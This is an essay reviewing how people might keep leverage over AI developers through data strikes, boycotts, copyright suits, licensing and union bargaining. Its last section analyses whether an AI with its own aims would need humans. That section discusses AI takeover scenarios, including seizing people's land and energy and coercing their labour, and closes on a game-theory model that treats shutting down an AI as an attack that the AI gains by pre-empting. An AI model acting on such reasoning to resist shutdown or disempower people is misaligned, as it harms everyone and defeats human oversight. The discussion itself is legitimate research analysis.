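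Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their power. Oman's sultan took over in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had a reason to win people over that had nothing to do with taxing them. This supports Drago's second reason and complicates the first. People whose work a government doesn't need can still have leverage if they can make trouble for it, but an army and police force of machines could remove that leverage too.

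The share of a state's revenue that comes from resources is a poor warning sign on its own. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether ordinary countries' revenues start to resemble those of resource states. They put the resource share at about 30% in Norway, 75% in Saudi Arabia and a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway is among the richest countries in the world and the Congo is among the five poorest, although their shares are nearly the same.

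### Keeping tacit knowledge in people's hands

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, suggest a way for people to stay economically relevant. They call tacit knowledge the "bedrock" of human relevance because much of it is local and missing from the internet. Collecting all of it centrally would require something like a microphone on every person, which people would resist. They would give each person an AI system that is trained on what that person knows and acts in their interest, rather than let a large company collect this knowledge. The person would own the system and keep what it earned.

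In the café example, this would mean recording the manager's knowledge in a system the manager owns. It could work if the manager actually controls the system and can take it to another chain. If the system runs on a company's servers under terms the company can change, the manager has made the recording that the chain wanted.

Ownership doesn't solve the problem of the two neighbours either. If 1,000 café managers have such systems and 20 sell theirs, the chain may learn enough from those 20 to do without the rest. The proposal is strongest for knowledge that differs a lot from person to person and changes often. Drago and Laine plan to build these systems themselves, so they have a stake in the idea.

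### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without human participation. A company that nobody will work for or buy from has to change, and so does a government whose soldiers refuse orders. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence over all three systems, even if no AI seizes power and no group plans it.

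Each step could look reasonable. A company that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A ministry uses AI to draft rules because the drafts are better, and later its staff can no longer follow how the rules fit together. People may come to prefer AI companions and AI-made entertainment, so that people have less influence on one another's beliefs.

Losses in one area also make it harder to recover in another. Voters might try to limit AI in the economy, for example, but AI companies could by then provide most of the tax revenue and much of the news. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence what happens to them.

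Kulveit's account differs from Drago and Laine's intelligence curse in who benefits. Under the intelligence curse, at least for a while, a small group of people controls the AI and stops needing everyone else. Kulveit argues that even the people at the top may lose control, because a chief executive who ignores the AI's advice would lose to a competitor who follows it.

Neither argument depends on AI needing human data. People could stop supplying anything useful for AI training and still do all the nursing and building. They could also keep supplying data after losing most of their jobs, but, as with the ten million contributors, each person might gain very little from it.

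### Votes, laws, shares and Norway

The most obvious objection to both arguments is that people don't have to be useful to have power. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. They vote, the law protects their claims, and younger people care about them. If AI put a population out of work, it could use its votes in the same way.

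The comparison is limited because today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Votes also count only as long as officials, courts and police respect the result. People currently do those jobs, and they can refuse an illegal order. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace them too, but a country can decide not to allow that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that law and public preference can keep decisions in human hands even where a central AI system would be more efficient.

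Ownership can give people an income that doesn't depend on anyone needing them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant, according to Drago and Laine. Withdrawing 3% a year would provide about $9,000 per person. A government could likewise hold shares in AI companies, and many people already own a few through their pensions. But share ownership is very unequal, and a country with no AI companies of its own would have to buy shares in foreign ones or tax them, and they could threaten to leave.

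Drago and Laine treat Norway as a real exception that other countries would find hard to copy, because it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. If AI works the same way, a country's institutions when it stops needing its workers will matter more than how many people supplied the data.

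## How people have tried to use that power, and what they obtained

Users, authors, publishers and workers have been trying to bargain with technology companies for years. Vincent and colleagues write that ordinary users can withhold their data, give it to a competitor, or spoil it by supplying data meant to make a system worse. Spoiling data lets a small group do a lot of damage, but it involves deception, may be illegal, and can harm other users. If the company finds and deletes the bad data, the group has achieved no more than it would have by withholding its data.

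The other methods require more than a user account. People can block crawlers only if they control a website, and can sue only if they hold a legal right. Strikes and joint negotiations require an organisation.

### Withholding data

People can join a data strike while still using a service, by opting out of tracking and of having their data used for training. If they also delete their old data, regulators can sometimes make the company delete models trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

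In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. When a random 30% of users deleted their ratings but kept using the system as guests, its score for good recommendations fell from 77.4% to 76.7% on the smaller of two sets of ratings. This removed half the benefit of personalisation, since ranking films by their average rating, without personalisation, would have lowered the score by 1.4 points. If the same people had left altogether, the score would have fallen to 53.9%, because the company would have lost them as customers too.

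| Strike by 30% of users | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost across all users | 50% | 37% |
| Benefit lost by people who did not strike | 25% | 4% |

In the simulation on the larger dataset, most of the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations. Chatbot users who switch off training give up nothing, because they still get the same model as everyone else, but this also means their strike lacks that main source of damage.

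A 30% strike is also hard to organise. At Netflix it would have taken about 55 million people, according to Quartz. The researchers thought 30% was realistic because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had boycotted or chosen a product for political reasons. But those people weren't all boycotting the same company at the same time.

A group with unusual tastes can do more harm in a narrow area. When half the horror fans went on strike in the simulation, the quality of recommendations fell about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else, although both drops were small. Such a strike would mainly hurt people like the organisers, some of whom they might want to recruit.

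*Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) traces user strikes to at least 2009, when users of the Spanish social network Tuenti protested against its terms of service. Two later protests show how such strikes tend to fail. In June 2023, moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums over new charges for outside apps that read the site's data. Reddit kept the charges and told moderators it could replace them. In 2024, some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, tried to delete their answers after the company agreed to supply data to OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. Both companies controlled the archive and could hold out longer than their contributors.

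### Moving data to a competitor

Users can avoid some of these problems by giving their data to a competitor, which Vincent and his co-authors call conscious data contribution. Extra data helps a small company far more than losing the same amount hurts a large one. In some of Vincent and Hecht's simulations (*Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, 2021), a small competitor that received data from 20% of users could get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance. The competitor still needs money and customers, and users need a practical way to export their data.

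The largest recent test was QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to leave ChatGPT. It began in January 2026 and grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused. The organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), that figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website, so not all of them necessarily left ChatGPT.

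The boycott of ChatGPT affected its use less than headlines suggested. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of the app rose 295% in a day. But it had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier, and worldwide use rose 3% the following Monday. Claude gained users and overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*), although ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large.

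A survey by Epoch AI (2026) found that the share of American adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.3% in early April, which would be about 3.5 million more people. Epoch AI didn't ask why people had switched, and the first round began three days after the surge in uninstalls, so the survey has no figure from before the boycott. The rise is also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the fact that ten services were tested.

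In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) considers what would happen if ten million people left ChatGPT. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026. He calls this a rounding error. But OpenAI also had to weigh the loss against its gain from the Pentagon contract, and $120 million a year is a lot compared with the contract's reported value of $200 million.

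The boycott may have helped win a concession. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 3 March OpenAI was renegotiating the contract to add an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and questions from its own employees, so we can't tell how much the boycott contributed. The loss of data almost certainly contributed nothing, because losing a few million people's chats for three days could not have made a model noticeably worse.

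The campaign was still asking people to delete ChatGPT in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). In September the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI, on safety grounds, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). That asks much more of people than deleting ChatGPT, because they can't switch to another system such as Claude.

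### Withholding scarce expertise and tests

Nick Vincent has revised his argument since 2021. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), he accepts that very large training sets have made it harder for users to damage a model's general abilities. He thinks the power has moved to scarce data, especially expert knowledge and the material developers use to test their models. As companies sell AI for more kinds of work, more people may be among the perhaps ten true experts in something a developer needs to get right.

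Suppose ten specialists in a rare disease have 200 unpublished cases with confirmed diagnoses. A developer wants to sell its model to hospitals, which want to know that it works on this disease. The specialists could test the model on their cases themselves, charge for each test, and keep the diagnoses private. If they hand over the cases, the developer can train on them and needs the specialists less. But it still needs them to state publicly that the model passed, which may be what the hospitals want most.

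Vincent gives no example of a group that has won something this way. The specialists would also need to own the cases, which a hospital or its patients might dispute, and to stop any specialist from selling separately.

For ordinary users, he recommends switching off training by default, exporting important chats and changing services from time to time. These steps take little effort because most chatbot data is text and easy to move. They make a later boycott easier, even if they have no measurable effect on a model today.

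### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Website owners can refuse on behalf of everyone who writes for them. They usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they want to keep out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites whose text appears in common training collections. In C4, one large collection, sites that provided about 5% of the text had fully blocked AI crawlers, most of them within the previous year. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the figure was 28%.

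Those sites had blocked new copying, but anyone who already had C4, which comes from a 2019 copy of the web, could keep using it. Blocking therefore works best for sites that regularly publish new material, such as news or software documentation.

Compliance with a robots.txt file is voluntary. TollBit, which sells tools for charging AI crawlers, reported that AI bots ignored these files in about 13% of their requests by mid-2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. A refusal has more force in the European Union, where a 2019 directive lets companies copy text they have lawful access to for data mining, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form.

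Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, can block crawlers that ignore a site's instructions not to crawl it. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, and that December its chief executive said it had stopped 416 billion requests in five months. A bot may request the same page thousands of times, so developers may have lost access to far fewer pages than that.

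Cloudflare also began a trial of paid crawling. When a crawler requests a page, the site replies with a price, and the crawler must pay to get the page. A local newspaper that charged one cent a page for 50,000 articles would earn $500 from each developer that copied them all, which is less than a reporter's weekly pay. To earn more, it would need crawlers to return often for new articles.

Some site owners rely too heavily on Google's search crawler to block it. In 2025 publishers complained that Google also used this crawler to supply its AI summaries, so a site couldn't keep its content out of the summaries without disappearing from search results.

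### Suing

Lawsuits have produced the largest single payment so far. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American law allows without permission. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a library.

Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,100 each. The law allowed damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic could have owed up to $72 billion, and even a small chance of that would be a good reason to settle.

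Authors will receive less than the headline figure. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 for each of the 440,490 claimed works, after lawyers' fees and other costs. If a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally gets half, which leaves the author about $1,560. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Authors get nothing for books whose copyright their publishers failed to register. In August, law firms filed two appeals over lawyers' fees, and a copyright owner filed a third against the settlement's terms. These appeals could delay payment.

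The settlement is weak evidence of what books are worth as training data. Anthropic stated that neither pirated collection was in the training text of any model it had released commercially. Under Alsup's ruling, it could also have trained on the same books if it had bought them. At a hypothetical $20 a copy, all 482,460 would have cost less than $10 million. Anthropic paid about 150 times that because it had obtained pirated copies instead.

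The case did let contributors bargain as a group, which they usually fail to do. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and anyone who doesn't opt out is included. Three authors could therefore bargain for the owners of nearly half a million works. People filed claims for 91% of those works, whereas by some estimates fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in a typical settlement.

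In the settlement, the authors gave up only claims about Anthropic's copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later copying or over its models' outputs. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. About 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and filed their own lawsuits.

Copyright owners won another important case in September 2026, when Thomson Reuters defeated Ross Intelligence on appeal. Ross, a startup that has since closed, had built a legal research tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, using material derived from Westlaw that included its headnotes (short summaries of points of law). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

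Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the court's reasoning also threatens chatbot developers. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross had used a competitor's work to build a direct substitute for that work, and it will be harder to show that a general chatbot replaces any particular book.

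American law was still unsettled on 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Alsup's decision and the ruling for Meta in the same month both depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes notes in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). This uncertainty helps authors in negotiations, because a developer may pay to avoid the risk of losing in court.

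European courts have also reached different results. In November 2025 a Munich court found OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. The claim came from GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain. A developer may therefore be able to avoid a country's copyright law by training its model elsewhere.

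### Licensing

A licence usually gives the developer a convenient supply of data, such as a feed of new articles, along with a promise that the owner won't sue. The contract sets out how long the developer can use the data, and whether it can be used for training, quoted in answers, or both. The terms below come from press reports, because companies seldom publish them.

| Owner | Developer | Reported terms |
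|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year, from 2024 |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services, from 2024 |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years, with half going to the author, from 2024 |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year, from 2025 |

Reddit's deal is the clearest case of a developer paying because it needs data. People post new material on Reddit every day, much of it about products and events that older text doesn't cover, and Reddit can cut off official access to it. Reddit's users wrote the posts, but the company receives the money. Even if it had shared the whole fee equally among the roughly 73 million daily users it had at the time, each would have received about 80 cents a year.

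The HarperCollins price probably had more to do with the law. Microsoft could have bought the books in a shop, but in 2024 no court had yet ruled on whether a developer could train a chatbot on books it had bought. Authors could refuse the offer, and those who accepted got $2,500. Most authors in the Anthropic settlement got less money and had less choice.

News deals are harder to interpret because developers may be paying mainly to show recent articles in their models' answers. They could still need articles for that even if they no longer needed news for training. Small publishers often get no offer because their articles aren't worth the cost of negotiating a contract.

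### Striking at work

Workers can also refuse to do new work. In the best-known example involving AI, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, represented nearly everyone the big studios could hire to write scripts. The studios needed new scripts to keep making films and programmes, and American law protects employees who strike together.

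Under the agreement, studios can't count AI-written text as source material, because doing so would reduce the writer's pay and credit. They also can't force writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI. The union estimated that the whole contract was worth $233 million a year, or about $20,000 per writer, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike.

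The writers won no payment for the use of their scripts to train AI. The agreement only preserved the union's right to argue that such use was forbidden. The studios, which needed the writers' labour, weren't training the leading language models, so the strike put little pressure on the companies that were.

Actors also went on strike in 2023, for 118 days, and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. Video game performers won similar protections in 2025 after a strike that lasted almost a year. In late 2024, the Writers Guild urged studios to take legal action against companies that had trained AI on its members' work. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image generator company, in June 2025, but the suit was over the studios' own characters.

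People who do data work have found it harder to organise. More than 150 content moderators and data workers voted to form a union in Nairobi in 2023, but outsourcing companies can move contracts to another country. In 2025 more than 200 contractors who rated answers for Google's AI lost their jobs during a dispute about pay and conditions, according to Wired. Some said their employer had punished workers for organising. Short projects and secret clients also make it difficult for data workers to find one another. The engineers whose keystrokes Meta recorded could protest together more easily because they shared an employer.

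### Bargaining over information together

Several groups want to make joint bargaining possible for people who don't share an employer. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the problem that information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. It proposes that journalists, researchers and others pool their rights and appoint a trusted organisation to negotiate for them. The organisation could ask for money and for limits on how developers use the data. Members would have to block crawlers at the same time, because developers won't pay for data they can take for free.

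The non-profit RadicalxChange, whose president, Matthew Prewitt, co-wrote that paper, calls its version sectoral data bargaining. Its *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two pilots. In one, British choirs contributed to a set of recordings that an organisation manages on their behalf. The other is a tool that lets news organisations control who trains AI on their articles. A new set of choir recordings is a good place to start because developers don't already have a copy. Neither pilot has yet shown that a large developer will accept such an organisation's terms.

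In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar propose a public data trust, a national body that would collect text from the web, add data from paid workers and users, and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money could support artists, websites, and people who lose their jobs. A 1% royalty on the $30 billion that OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026 would raise $300 million, or about 90 cents per American.

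The trust would have to check that developers used only its data. A developer could save copies of its model during training and record the data used between each copy and the next. The trust would then repeat the training between a few of those copies and see whether it got the same result. The trust could also hide markers in the text that a model would learn only by training on it. Chan and colleagues admit that these checks are expensive and that developers might evade them. They also think a complete ban on scraping would be impractical, because researchers and archives depend on it, so the trust would need other ways to make developers join.

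**Competition law** is the main obstacle for independent contributors. Employees can form a union, but if a thousand freelance journalists agree on a minimum price, a court may treat the agreement as price fixing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to publish a "safe harbor", a set of conditions under which joint bargaining would be legal. They acknowledge that sellers could abuse the safe harbor to form a cartel. Since 2022, European Commission guidelines have let some self-employed people bargain together, and collecting societies like GEMA have long sold licences on behalf of thousands of musicians.

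Free riders can undermine a group by selling separately, or by enjoying its gains without sharing the costs. One answer is to include people automatically and let them leave, as in the Anthropic case. Nordic countries do something similar with extended collective licences, which let an organisation that represents enough authors also license the work of those who never joined. The chance to leave protects people who dislike the terms, but if the most valuable contributors leave, the group has less to sell.

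**A developer can also stop using the material instead of paying for it.** Canada passed a law in 2023 that made large platforms bargain with news publishers. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The publishers got nothing from Meta because it thought it could do without their articles.

Foreign developers could scrape the same web pages without paying and then undercut developers that do pay. A country can reduce this advantage by applying its rules to every model sold there, wherever it was trained. The European Union's AI Act partly does this by requiring any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. A country with a small market has less power to make developers comply, and such rules don't stop people from downloading an open model.

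Synthetic data weakens a trust even if everyone follows the rules. For this reason, Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a trust should start early, before models could produce more of their own training text. Developers have since begun using models to produce training text on a huge scale. A trust could ask for royalties on any text written by a model that had learned from its data, but it would then have to trace that text through several generations of models, some of them trained by companies that never signed a contract with it.

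## How to judge whether an AI with its own aims would need people

Boycotts and lawsuits might have no influence on an AI system with aims its developer did not choose. Some people hope such a system would still look after us because it would need something that only people can supply.

The hope that machines would need people is older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published an essay called *Darwin among the Machines*, which predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*). Butler thought they would keep us because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He expected them to treat us roughly as we treat horses and dogs, and thought we might even live better that way, but he still ended the essay by calling for a war to the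 death against the machines.

In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was preparing a survey of ideas for dealing with dangerous AI. One of his headings was "They Will Need Us", for the claim that AI will always need something people have and will therefore preserve them. He asked readers online for examples because he had found only two: Butler's essay and a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas that human mathematicians can recognise truths no machine can prove. One reader replied that Lucas's argument, even if correct, would show only that people aren't machines. A machine might not need the truths it couldn't prove.

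Arguments that AI will need us generally have the same form:

1. The AI will want some good or service.
2. People can supply it.
3. Nothing else can supply it as cheaply, counting the land and energy that people use.
4. Supplying it takes living people in decent conditions.

Therefore the AI will keep people alive and treat them well.

The first two premises are often plausible. The arguments usually fail at the third or fourth, and they fail in different ways.

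### New data and varied views

An AI might solve problems better by consulting minds unlike its own. Human minds differ from an AI's and from one another, so the AI would keep people to consult.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a person and an AI together now play chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors using AI often diagnose patients worse than the AI does by itself. They add that a superintelligence that wanted variety could design many kinds of minds, which could differ from one another more than people do and use less energy.

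The chess and medical results show that involving people can worsen performance on particular tasks. They don't show that designed minds would vary in useful ways, and developers have found that synthetic text easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. But even if that variety is hard to produce, to do without people the AI would only have to produce it with fewer resources than it takes to support eight billion people.

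A similar argument, that AI will need new data from people, applies less to an AI with no wish to sell to people or help them. Most of what only people can tell a developer is about people, such as what they will buy, what makes them angry and how they use words. A company needs to know these things because people are its customers. An AI without those aims would have little use for this information, except to persuade or outwit people still in its way.

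### A backup able to rebuild the machines

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reportedly told an interviewer that an AI would keep people as a kind of backup system. A disaster such as an extreme solar storm might destroy the machines but leave people alive, and the survivors would eventually build AI again.

People would rebuild machines, but not with this AI's aims. Having lost control once, they would probably try to build something different. An AI that wanted its own projects to continue would do better with sealed copies of itself and a small automatic factory at each of several sites. If five sites each had a 10% chance of failing in the disaster, independently of the others, all five would fail in only one such disaster in 100,000.

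The assumption that copies of an AI would fail independently is a strong one, because they may share a weakness. That possibility is the AI's best reason to keep people as a backup, since people are so unlike computers. It would need to keep a large population, because making computer chips takes thousands of specialised skills.

### Evidence about other civilisations

Humans are the only species known to have built AI. An AI that expected to meet machines from other planets might study humans to work out what those machines' makers were like and what aims the machines might have. By this argument, it would preserve people even if its only aim were to obtain gold atoms.

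Records might serve just as well as people, and some are easy to store. A human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, so the genomes of all eight billion people would fit on about 300,000 large hard drives. Brains are much harder to record. Nobody can yet scan a living brain in enough detail to reproduce what its owner knows, so for now people hold a great deal of information that no record contains. An AI that could make such scans, or simulate people accurately, would have much less use for living people.

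An AI that kept people for study might keep only a few. It might also put them through wars and famines like those in history, because such events are part of what it wants to study.

### Bees and farmers

Powerful animals often benefit from weaker ones, so a powerful AI may benefit from people, or may keep them in case they become useful later. People could wipe out honeybees, for example, but keep them because they pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves also benefit, because they find rodents more easily near the monkeys.

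These examples show that such an arrangement is possible. To judge how likely it is, we would also have to count the species that people have destroyed without meaning to. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of clearing a forest to build homes. The bees are safe from farmers only until someone invents a cheaper way to pollinate crops, and an AI might be very good at inventing such substitutes.

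The argument for keeping people in case they become useful is more promising, because it doesn't require anyone to name the use in advance. But an AI could preserve most of that possibility by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve, using a tiny fraction of the resources it would give up by leaving everyone alone.

### Being needed and being treated well

Being needed gives the weaker party leverage only if it can refuse, and a powerful AI might be able to prevent it from refusing. Egg farmers need hens, and many keep them in cages. Plantation owners in the American South needed the people they enslaved, which gave the owners a reason to stop those people from leaving.

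| What the AI wants from people | Would records or scans be enough? | Would people have to be free? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and repairing machines | No | No, the AI could force them to work |
| Varied views | Partly, since people have already written down many of their views | Probably, because frightened advisers tend to agree |
| A backup | No | No, and the AI might keep them away from computers |
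| Evidence about other civilisations | Yes, once the AI can make accurate scans | Only to study natural behaviour, and an illusion of freedom might do |
| Services like a bee's | No | No |

Only the argument from varied views gives the AI much reason to leave people free, and designed minds may be able to supply those views instead.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Trade is a better basis for hope, because an AI that needs nothing from people could still gain from trading with them. Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the common objection "We don't trade with ants" is mistaken about ants.

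Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops from other insects or leaving the kitchen. We could get almost none of this by force, because killing ants doesn't get pipes cleaned. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if it were sugar. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging and guesses that they could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria in return.

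At the $35 an hour Grace gives for human cleaning, $5 buys nearly nine minutes of a person's time, so the ants might not save much on an easy floor. She chose the floor because it is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage, and they would be worth much more inside a pipe.

She concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. An AI can talk to us, so this obstacle to trade doesn't apply. Even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the effort of removing it.

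Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. So her argument removes one reason to think AI wouldn't trade with people, but it doesn't show that AI would pay them enough to live on. If people offered to get out of an AI's way, the offer would also be worth no more than the trouble it saved. Someone who wants to build a house on an ants' nest might pay the ants to leave, if they could understand, but wouldn't pay them the value of the land.

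### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to expect trade even between very unequal parties. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains come from comparative advantage, which a country has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

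| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, in less time than it would have taken to make them all itself.

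If Freedonia is an AI and Sylvania is humanity, the example suggests that people could have work even when AI does everything better, because an hour of the AI's time might be so valuable that it would rather pay a person to do a simple job than spend the time on it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* and think this effect could keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people expect.

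Whether an AI would need people depends on whether its time is scarce. An AI can copy itself when it needs more labour, which a country can't do with its workers. If running another copy costs less than feeding a person, the AI will make a copy. Chips and electricity would still be limited, so people could stay employed for a while, though their pay might fall as chips became cheaper.

### When taking pays more than trading

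Yudkowsky's hot dog example assumes that Sylvania's workers are a fixed part of the world. He gives it to show that this assumption leaves out the land and energy used to keep them alive, which Freedonia could use for something else.

Suppose a person produces goods worth 2 units a year to an AI, and the AI could get 50 units a year from the land and energy that keep the person alive. If the AI pays 1 unit for the goods, it has these choices.

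| What the AI does | What it gains each year |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone and doesn't trade | Nothing |
| Trades | 1 |
| Takes the land and energy | 50, minus the cost of taking them |

Trading beats not trading, as Ricardo showed. But taking beats both unless it costs the AI more than 49 units a year.

Labour can become worth less than it costs to maintain, as happened with horses in Britain. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that 3.25 million horses worked there in 1901 and fewer than two million in 1924. Clark notes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an AI could also get rid of people and replace them with a better trading partner.

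An AI might refuse people even a tiny share of its resources. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't necessarily hand over the money just because he wouldn't miss it. Offering him a biscuit in exchange wouldn't help, because he can buy one for much less.

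One could reply that an AI might be content with a small share of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good argument that companies will keep building ambitious systems, but it doesn't show how ambitious those systems will be or how easily one could take what it wanted.

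The example of 2 units and 50 units also changes if the person owns the land and the AI respects that ownership. The person can then rent the land out for up to 50 units a year, far more than their work is worth, as long as they can live somewhere cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that people should worry mainly about whether AI systems will respect property rights, and less about the systems' aims. If the systems do respect those rights, people could live on their wealth after their work had lost its value.

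Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI could follow the rules and still ruin people, by selling them addictive products or persuading them to accept a long series of bad deals. The more basic problem is that it is unclear what would make an AI respect ownership when it could gain more by taking what people own.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think the law could change which actions serve an AI system's goals. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have goals that conflict with ours. Such a system might win a conflict with humanity but would risk losing.

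In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good, so shutting an AI down counts as one. The table lists the AI's payoff first, then humanity's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

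If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by doing nothing. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by doing nothing. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

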